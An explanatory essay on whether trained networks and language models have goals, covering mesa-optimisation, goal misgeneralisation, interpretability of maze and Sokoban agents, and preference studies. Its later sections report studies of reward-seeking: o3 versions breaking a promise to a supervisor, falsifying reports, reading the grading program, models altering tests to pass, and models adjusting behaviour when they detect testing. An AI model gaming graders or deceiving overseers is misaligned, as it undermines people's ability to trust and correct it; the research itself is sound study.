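*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why the function used in training need not be a goal of the trained network. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched through possible caps for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score highly by an objective it explicitly represents.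 It calls a trained network that does this a "mesa-optimiser" and the network's objective a "mesa-objective".

A mesa-objective can differ from the training objective because training covers only some situations. Suppose a network is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. Rewarding it for reaching doors has the same effect as rewarding it for reaching red things, so a network that seeks red things gets a perfect score. The difference appears only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children.

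In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward itself. In the methods he discussed, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. The reward doesn't strengthen a tendency to seek button presses unless the robot was already acting on that tendency.

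One objection is that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that want it. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the only red object in a maze. This shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but not that it's unlikely. Turner also argued that agents would develop other goals before they had any concept of reward. That is plausible for a network trained from scratch on a single game, but much less plausible for a language model, which has already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, as Turner acknowledged in 2025.

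### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on learned objectives uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach, the agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

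The agent still collects many coins because they often lie in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. That small advantage may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A little variety in training can greatly change an agent's behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level and could then collect coins placed anywhere.

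*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains mathematically why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to correct a wrongly learned goal. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and is away from the right end in one training level in 1,000, and an agent that always runs right misses it in those levels. The agent loses only 0.01 points per level on average (0.001 × 10), so training that maximises the average score hardly corrects it. The paper proposes minimising the agent's worst expected shortfall instead, which here is the full 10 points, however rare such levels are.

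### Wanting the right end or expecting the coin there

The agent may want to reach the right end, which is the more natural reading, or it may want the coin and, after so many levels, reasonably expect to find it there. Both readings fit everything the agent did in training, as with the two courier robots that had different credences and utilities.

An agent that runs past a coin to the end of the level might want to reach the end, or it might want the coin and expect to find it there, as in training. Running past the coin counts against the second reading, because someone who wanted the coin would stop on seeing it, wherever she had expected it to be. The second reading holds only if the agent doesn't recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place, a possibility that Langosco and colleagues mention.

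The researchers also looked at the agent's critic, the component that predicts reward. Across 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This suggests that the critic had learned to associate reward with the end wall rather than the coin. But the critic doesn't choose the agent's actions. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. If the agent has a goal, it is probably to go right, not to reach the wall.

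The permeable wall is less useful for deciding whether the agent wants the coin, because someone who expected a coin at the wall and didn't find one might well look further on. A better test is whether the agent ever goes back for the coin. *CoinRun* reports that an agent trained by another method returned for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

Even this test may be unfair to the standard agent. The networks that Langosco and colleagues trained have no memory of earlier images, so the agent can't remember having already looked at the right end. This also makes it harder to say that the agent *expects* the coin to be there. After training, nothing the agent encounters can change that supposed expectation, so by Smith's test it is a poor candidate for a belief.

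A fairer experiment would use a network with memory and give it evidence that it knows how to use. Engineers could train it on levels where an arrow next to a picture of a gem shows which way the gem is, while coins are always on the right. They could then show it an arrow pointing left next to a picture of a coin. If the agent wants coins and has learned what the arrows mean, it should go left, but if it wants to reach the right end, it should ignore the arrow. Engineers could also have it watch many levels with coins in the middle, training it only to predict the next image and giving it no reward. This should change where it expects coins to be without reducing any desire to reach the right end.

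The agent might instead have no goal, only a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish goals from habits in a simple grid world. They compared how probable a path would be if an agent were pursuing one of many possible goals with how probable it would be if a "device" were following an arbitrary rule. The resulting probability that the path was an agent's was 0.9999 for a path to the place where the goal had been in training, and 0.0674 for a path that became random after the starting point moved. This is a good way to tell competent behaviour from confusion, but it uses only behaviour, so the lookup robot, which also goes to sensible places, might also be classified as an agent. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't show that the networks are mesa-optimisers.

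Another of their games suggests that training can turn a means into an end. The agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying. An instrumental desire for keys should disappear once the agent has enough to open every chest. The agent kept pursuing keys after that point, so if this pursuit is a desire at all, it looks more like an intrinsic one.

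### Editing a network that solves mazes

Researchers can test whether a network represents a goal by changing its internal activity and observing what it does. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

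The network's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two diverged, always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A prediction based on three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was short, even after the researchers allowed for the length of the path. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one goal, and that circumstances determine which one it pursues.

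About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a grid of numbers corresponding roughly to a map of the maze. Eleven of them were active mainly where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity in these eleven channels with activity from another maze. At the point where the routes diverged, the network's preferred move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The researchers could often send the network to a chosen part of the maze by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

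Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal, but the edits look more like changes to a belief. The network behaves as if the cheese were in the new place. It even tends to ignore imaginary cheese far from the top-right corner, just as it often ignores real cheese there. Similarly, someone could send Nora to the wrong cupboard by persuading her that the tea was in it, without changing how much she wanted tea.

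Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. The researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activity, the network usually behaved as if they had hidden the cheese, although in a few mazes the effect was different. The same vector worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This is roughly what should happen if the subtraction removes a belief that there is cheese in a particular place, since removing a desire for cheese should make the network indifferent to cheese everywhere.

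The researchers made a second vector by comparing a maze that had an open path to the extreme top-right corner with one that had no such path. Adding the vector drew the network towards the corner, and they suggest that it raises the "priority" of going there. That would be a change in something like a desire. But the two mazes differed in their layout, so the vector might instead make the network represent a path that doesn't exist. Subtracting the vector didn't reduce the network's tendency to go to the corner, which is surprising if the vector measures priority.

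The eleven channels might also both describe where the cheese is and direct the network towards it, like the hen's call, rather than being just a belief or just a desire. The network has only ever used the position of the cheese to go there. To find out, one could train the network further to avoid cheese whenever the walls are blue. If the channels still tracked the cheese in the same way while the network moved away from it, they would be purely descriptive, and something else in the network would make it approach or avoid cheese.

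### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

Sokoban takes much more planning than going to a visible piece of cheese. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, without any built-in means of predicting the results of its actions. They looked for evidence that it forms plans, evaluates them by their consequences and acts on them.

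The researchers detected the agent's plans with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe used 32 numbers from inside the network to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. It did far better than a probe given only the board, so the network must have computed much of the answer. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. In some puzzles the network first represented an obvious route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, its plans became more accurate.

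The researchers then altered the agent's plans in 400 puzzles. In half of them the agent could take a short or a long way to the boxes, and in the other half it could push a box along a short or a long route. The researchers added activity that meant "never" to squares on the short route, and activity for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on which layer of the network they edited, the agent took the long way to the boxes in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, and pushed the box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in only 28 to 34 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent of cases respectively.

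Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and could predict its box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They could edit the network to make it follow a poor plan, but once they stopped, it usually formed and followed a better one. This suggests that something besides the plan keeps the agent working towards a solution. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they edited only one square at a time, and the rest of the network may have kept parts of the original plan.

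They found no sign that the network compares the values of complete plans, though they had little confidence in this result. A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains how the network could choose a plan without such a comparison. Certain channels each store future moves in a particular direction. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. An obstacle produces negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it. Where two paths compete, the more active one suppresses the other. Wiping the stored activity of the 59 channels that held the plan reduced the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent, while wiping 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

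According to the 2025 analysis, the network is a mesa-optimiser whose learned values differ from the training reward. In training, the network lost 0.1 points for each step, so shorter routes scored higher. Its channels don't represent the length of a route. The network usually takes the shorter route because that path connects first, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one. An observer who inferred the network's utilities from its choices would conclude that it assigns higher values to short routes, but its preference for them comes only from how it builds paths.

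It is less clear whether the network meets the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser. It considers several possible paths and selects among them. But it has no separate entry for getting boxes onto targets, unlike the courier robot, which has one for a fast delivery. That aim seems to lie in the connections that start paths at the targets and strengthen the paths that reach the targets.

More recent work suggests that detecting a network's plans is easier than understanding how it uses them. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a network trained to play Sokoban and asked whether it planned. The teams weren't shown the paper by Bush and colleagues, but on average they rediscovered 8.33 of its 11 main findings. They were best at detecting representations of future moves and worse at altering them to change the network's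 behaviour. They didn't discover that the network plans both forwards and backwards.

### What a represented goal must do

A plan specifies the means to a goal, so it isn't itself a goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) say that goals guide rational behaviour and combine flexibly with other goals and with knowledge of the world. They don't offer these properties as strict conditions, but the properties and the experiments together suggest three tests for whether an internal state represents a goal.

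The state must combine with different beliefs to produce different actions. Psychologists test this in rats by moving the water in a maze the rats have learned. If a rat soon stops going to the old place, that is evidence that it has a goal and not just a habit. The CoinRun agent has not passed a test like this. The test has to take account of what the agent believes, because an agent with an inaccurate map may walk away from the thing it is looking for. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore judges agents' behaviour against their internal beliefs as well as the facts.

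The state must also persist when the agent changes its means. The planning courier's entry for the office persists when the robot has to switch from the lift to the stairs. A Sokoban plan fails this test because the network replaces it when a route turns out to be blocked. Whatever leads the network to make a new plan for the same boxes and targets is a better candidate.

Finally, editing the state must redirect behaviour. The maze experiments show that editing a belief does this too, so an edit to a goal should also leave the system's beliefs about its surroundings unchanged. If an engineer changes the planning courier's entry for the office from 10 to 0, the robot goes to reception instead but still correctly predicts that the lift leads to the office. The edit should also work wherever the office is and whichever way the robot would otherwise have gone, unlike the cheese vector, which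 worked only near one spot.

In the Sokoban network, the corresponding edit would make the agent push boxes onto some other kind of square while it still registered where the targets were. The closest experiment in the 2024 study was an attempt to change which target the network would fill next. On average, these edits changed the agent's actions as intended in only 4.6 per cent of cases, compared with 49.3 per cent for edits to a box's planned direction.

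## Whether language models have desires

The Sokoban network only pushes boxes, so researchers have a fair idea of what goal to look for. A language model can discuss philosophy, write a computer program and play a pirate, and it may seem to want something different each time. It is also less clear which system would have the desire.

### Models, assistants and agents

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how engineers train these models. In pretraining, they adjust the network to better predict each next token in a huge body of text, often trillions of words long. This produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In post-training, they train it further on example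 conversations and on people's rankings of its replies. Engineers also train many recent models with reinforcement learning on problems such as coding tasks, where an automatic grader scores the answers.

The *model* is the trained network. The *assistant*, such as ChatGPT, is what users talk to, and the model generates the assistant's replies one token at a time. An *agent* is a larger program that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to files, web browsers and other tools. Thousands of agents can use one model at once, each with different instructions, so an agent might want to book a flight even if the model doesn't.

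Language models are pretrained to predict tokens, but that objective isn't a full description of what they do, and more training follows pretraining. People who argue that a language model can't want anything because it only predicts tokens overlook both points. Millière and Buckner call this mistake the "redescription fallacy". Avoiding it doesn't settle whether a language model has desires, and the question was also open for the networks trained on games.

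### A goal stored as a sentence

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini base their case in *AI Wellbeing* on agents rather than language models. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is an agent with a short written biography that includes its goals. The program records the agent's observations in English in a "memory stream". It uses a language model to rate the memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as things happen.

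One resident's biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent visited every other resident to invite them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if desires are dispositions to act, the agent desires the party. They reason that the sentence about the party in its biography, together with its recorded observations, disposes it to do what would tend to bring the party about if its beliefs were true.

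Interpretationists can reach the same conclusion more directly, because little besides the goal connects those conversations. The agents also consult their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new, which is one of the effects Sinhababu expects of a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the objection that desire requires consciousness.

The sentence about the party works much like the 10 in the courier robot's table. A programmer can find it, and changing "party" to "chess tournament" should lead the agent to organise a tournament while its memories of its neighbours stay the same. The agent also has far more ways to pursue its goal than the courier does.

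The language model does something less like wanting. It receives a description of someone who wants to hold a party and writes a plausible plan for that person. A novelist can do the same for a character without wanting a party herself. But the novelist's character never sends any invitations, while the Smallville agent does invite its neighbours, at least in the simulation. The invitations are a good reason to ascribe the desire to the agent, but not to the model.

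### Invented names and long plans

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) considers the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a photocopier, with no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, any meaning in the text it produces must come from the human text it was trained on. Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view against the objection that models write new sentences. A simple program that replaced names at random might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence may be new, but its meaning comes from the old words and sentence structure.

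The reference of a name that a language model invents is harder to explain than that of a name it learned from its training text. Suppose a model writes a sorting routine and calls it "quillsort". Nobody has used that word for that routine before, so its reference can't come from the training text. The reference would be easy to explain if the model intended to name the routine, and an interpretationist can take this as evidence that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions.

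Lederman and Mahowald don't argue that interpretationism is true, and someone who rejects it could say that the name refers to the routine only once a programmer starts using it for the routine. That reply is less convincing when an agent names a routine and uses it for hours before any human reads the code. But an intention to name a routine is very modest, and we can infer little from it about what else the system might want.

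Coding agents provide stronger evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that these agents divide a large task into smaller ones, write code in several files, test it and try something else when a plan fails. An interpretationist can say that the agent has beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to follow its current plan, which it often writes out as a list. It doesn't matter much that the agent acts only through text, since we would still think that a person who could act only by typing had beliefs and desires.

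This behaviour meets Bennett's unity condition better than anything the courier does. The agent may correct a formula after one failed test and install a missing package after another, but both actions bring the program closer to working. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless think the evidence is inconclusive.

### Prompts, users and memory

The most serious objection, in their view, is that language models are unstable. A slight change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as using various means to reach one goal. One reply they suggest is that each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry, while another wants to write a poem. Another is that the model may have a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always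 say what it believes.

The separate-agents reply works well when the conversations set different tasks. It works less well when swapping the order of two options reverses the model's choice between them, because a change in order is a strange reason to say there are two agents with opposite desires. The idea of an underlying goal is easier to test, since such a goal should have predictable effects across many tasks.

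People can acquire desires from other people's requests, which weakens the objection that an agent lacks desires because users choose its goals. An employee whose manager asks her to find a cheaper supplier may come to want to find one, though probably only in order to do her job. An agent's goal might likewise depend on a more basic aim of doing what the user asks. If so, the agent should drop the task as soon as the user cancels it. If it kept trying to finish, finishing the task would look more like something it wanted for its own sake.

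Butlin, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, sets a higher standard. He thinks a system with desires must use its goals in practical reasoning and must have acquired a coherent, integrated set of goals through learning. Most language agents get their goals from designers, so on his view they don't have desires in a substantial, human-like sense. The agents of late 2026 choose many of their own subgoals when they work for hours or days, but these subgoals still serve the task that someone gave them.

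Goldstein and Levinstein also note that agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. This objection is much weaker now that many agents keep notes between sessions. It was never decisive, because a person with severe amnesia still wants things, and whatever training leaves in a model's parameters is there in every session. Memory matters more for desires that an agent might acquire in use. Suppose an agent records that its user hates late-night messages and stops sending them. If it resumes sending them when the user's habits change, it probably learned a fact about the user rather than acquiring a new aversion.

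Raphaël Millière has argued that current training methods give language models only shallow dispositions, which depend heavily on the prompt. An agent's behaviour reflects its pretraining, its later training, the deploying company's standing instructions and the user's requests, with no clear ranking among them. An agent that pursues one goal for days, working around obstacles, is more stable than Millière's argument implies.

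But a long task also gives an agent more text that could change its behaviour. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses experiments by Geng and colleagues, who asked models questions such as whether single-use plastics should be banned, and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated a subject or read about it, both their answers and their choices shifted. So although memory can preserve an agent's goals between sessions, what the agent remembers might also gradually change them.

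### Utility functions fitted to forced choices

If models have stable values, their choices should be consistent with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models with 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options reversed, because the order can affect the answer.

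The models weren't perfectly consistent, so the researchers used a statistical model in which an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next. For an outcome x, the utility follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the result is Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

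Larger models had more definite preferences and were less likely to have cyclic ones, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Random choices would form cycles in 25 per cent of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems. They report some disturbing values, including cases where a model valued AIs above humans.

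The results are good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently, but weaker evidence about how much more a model values one outcome than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured those differences with lotteries, but here the estimates come from how reliably the model chooses one outcome over the other. A model that preferred one outcome only slightly, but always chose it, would seem to prefer it strongly.

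It is also doubtful that the answers express desires. The courier takes the lift to make a fast delivery, but a model that answers "A" is not given a parrot and has little reason to expect one. It might be reporting which outcome it judges better, or giving the answer it expects an assistant to give, as it might when it refuses. Either could produce a consistent ranking.

### Offering models what they prefer

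Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models are motivated by the outcomes they prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, they first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome, including policies and saving the lives of people from different countries. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices not used for fitting, which replicated the earlier finding of coherent preferences.

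They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. In one version of the prompt, the outcome was among those the model had ranked highest, and in the other it was among the lowest. Other language models judged the two pieces of work without being told which prompt had produced each.

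| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" in describing the model | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well made a large difference to the judged quality of their work, so they could evidently do better and the judges could recognise it. If the fitted utilities measured motivation, a larger difference in utility should have produced a larger difference in quality, but it didn't. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives led to no better work than having nothing at stake.

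One explanation is that the models didn't believe the sponsor was real. Urging them to try harder could still work, since a model can follow that instruction without believing that anything depends on its effort. The result for harmful outcomes counts somewhat against this explanation, because a model that ignored the sponsor should have done equally good work whatever the sponsor planned to fund. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the wording alone might have made the work worse.

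The preferences have some effects outside the forced choices. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. This suggests that a model's preferences influence its advice more than its effort. A person who recommended one charity over another but would work no harder for it might have an opinion about the charities without much desire to help.

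Consistent rankings also don't guarantee consistent amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much people would pay for things. If a model estimates that a customer would pay 12 dollars for a mug and 5 for a pen, it should also estimate that 7 dollars would make up for getting the pen instead of the mug. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models were judging other people's preferences, so this finding doesn't contradict the results on models' own choices, but the same check could be applied to those choices.

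### Changing a belief to reveal a desire

Reinforcement learning might give a model a goal that forced choices don't reveal, such as satisfying the grader that scores its work. If the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what they want. The CoinRun agent's goal was hard to identify for the same reason as long as the coin was at the right end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two aims by changing what models believed.

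The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as memos and style guides, and trained two copies of a model on them. In one copy's documents, graders preferred lists in the programming language Python to be written with a comprehension, while users preferred a loop. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what graders and users wanted, never what models did. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.

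Suppose the model cares to degree g about satisfying the grader and to degree u about satisfying users. If nothing else favours either style, the values are as follows.

| What the copy believes | Value of a comprehension | Value of a loop | Choice if g is greater than u |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | g | u | Comprehension |
| The grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | u | g | Loop |

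If u is greater than g, both choices reverse. If g and u are equal, the new beliefs make no difference, just as no news about the lift would change the choice of a courier that valued all outcomes equally. The experiment therefore directly tests for belief-desire structure. A desire combines with beliefs to produce action, so if the beliefs change and the desire doesn't, the action should change to one that would satisfy the desire according to the new beliefs.

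Giving the grader and users opposite tastes rules out the possibility that a model follows the grader's taste in order to please its users. Changing only the models' belief about the grader would have left this possibility open, because in early trials models inferred that other people shared the grader's taste.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The grader-pleasing model used comprehensions far more often when it believed the grader wanted them and users didn't than when it believed the reverse. The difference was 81 percentage points on short tasks. The method usually identified the right target, although the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think training had not fully overcome that model's existing tendency to favour the grader.

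They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed much less for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law. This is evidence that training made the models more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to anything they had read.

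Another experiment used two versions of the documents. In one, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other, these preferences were swapped. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose whether to break the promise to complete a coding task.

| | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
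|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave a similar pattern.

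Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model might have one underlying goal of pleasing the user. Given these results, pleasing the grader is a better candidate for the late version of o3, at least on these tasks. The results also show why Turner's argument that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking is less reassuring for language models, which have already learned what graders are.

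Further evidence came from two models trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that had learned to cheat on coding problems by altering the tests. In the comparison of comprehensions and loops, the average difference in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for one model, against 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, the figures were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a few tricks.

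The experiments don't establish whether the models want the grader's approval for its own sake. A model might satisfy its grader only to avoid further training that would change its other goals, and Højmark and colleagues count both cases as reward-seeking. One could try to distinguish them by convincing a model that its training is over and that the scores no longer affect anything. A model that wanted approval only as a means should then stop seeking it.

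Training might also have linked "the grader rewards this" directly to doing it, without a separate desire, as with the hen's call. Some of the o3 versions searched for the grading program and read it in up to a third of attempts on some tests. Taking different steps towards the same end is more like acting on a desire, though each step could be a separate habit.

The o3 results are also limited because they come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers didn't compare the models broadly on unrelated prompts. A difference in the grader's favour shows only that the model gives the grader more weight than one particular rival. Something the researchers didn't test might matter more than either.

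### Intentions and the need for behaviour

Other researchers look inside models for states that work like intentions. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#26 Iwan Williams*), the philosopher Iwan Williams contrasts believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put some there. An intention also involves more commitment than a desire does. Someone can want to spend the evening both at home and at the cinema, but can't sensibly intend to do both.

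Friedman and Duede list the five features of intentions that Williams looks for. An intention has the function of making the world match its content, and it can concern something far in the future. It can be abstract enough to be carried out in many ways. It involves commitment, meaning it fits with the person's other intentions and resists reconsideration. Finally, it is central to planning.

Williams considers two kinds of internal state. A *function vector* is a pattern of activity that represents a task the model has picked up from a few examples, such as giving the opposite of each word, and causes the model to perform it. An *output feature* directly affects which tokens the model is likely to produce. In one experiment, a model writing a rhyming couplet had features for possible final words before it wrote the second line.

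Williams concludes that these states can be abstract, can concern text at least ten tokens ahead and plausibly have the function of bringing about what they represent. The evidence for commitment and planning is weaker. When the model settles on "hat" as its rhyme, the alternative "cat" still influences how it writes the line. Williams thinks that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours. He says in the interview that whether they are intentions may have no clear yes or no answer, because a state can have some features of an intention and lack others.

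Friedman and Duede doubt that the influence of "cat" counts against commitment. People often keep a second plan in mind and let it affect how they carry out the first. Someone planning a picnic might choose a park near a museum in case it rains and still be just as committed to the picnic. One would have to see what the model does when its first choice becomes impossible to tell whether it is doing something similar.

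They conclude more generally that evidence from inside a model can't show which mental states it has unless researchers also study its behaviour in many circumstances. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Similarly, a probe might find that a model treats a statement as true without showing whether the model believes it or only accepts it. Researchers would also need to see how the model behaves when the stakes change, because what someone accepts depends on what is at stake, while a belief should stay the same.

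The argument applies equally to desire. A state that represents a finished program might be a goal, a prediction or a memory of the user's request, and only its effects in different situations would show which. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about internal evidence because researchers can inspect every part of a language model, which they can't do with a brain. But researchers can have complete access to a network's activity without knowing what role that activity plays.

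Behavioural evidence also has limits. The two couriers made all the same choices despite having different credences and utilities, so only examining their internals would reveal the difference. Language models can also detect that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Højmark and colleagues quote an exchange in which a model sided with users over the grader because it predicted that graders would reward this.

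Experiments that change a model's internal activity and then observe its behaviour avoid some of these problems. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found internal activity that represented the grader. When they steered the model against this representation during training, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. As in the maze experiments, the steering could have affected either a belief or a desire. The model might have cared less about the grader or lost track of what the grader rewarded. Researchers could test this by asking the altered model what the grader rewards. If it still answered correctly but no longer acted on the answer, that would be evidence that the steering had weakened something like a desire.
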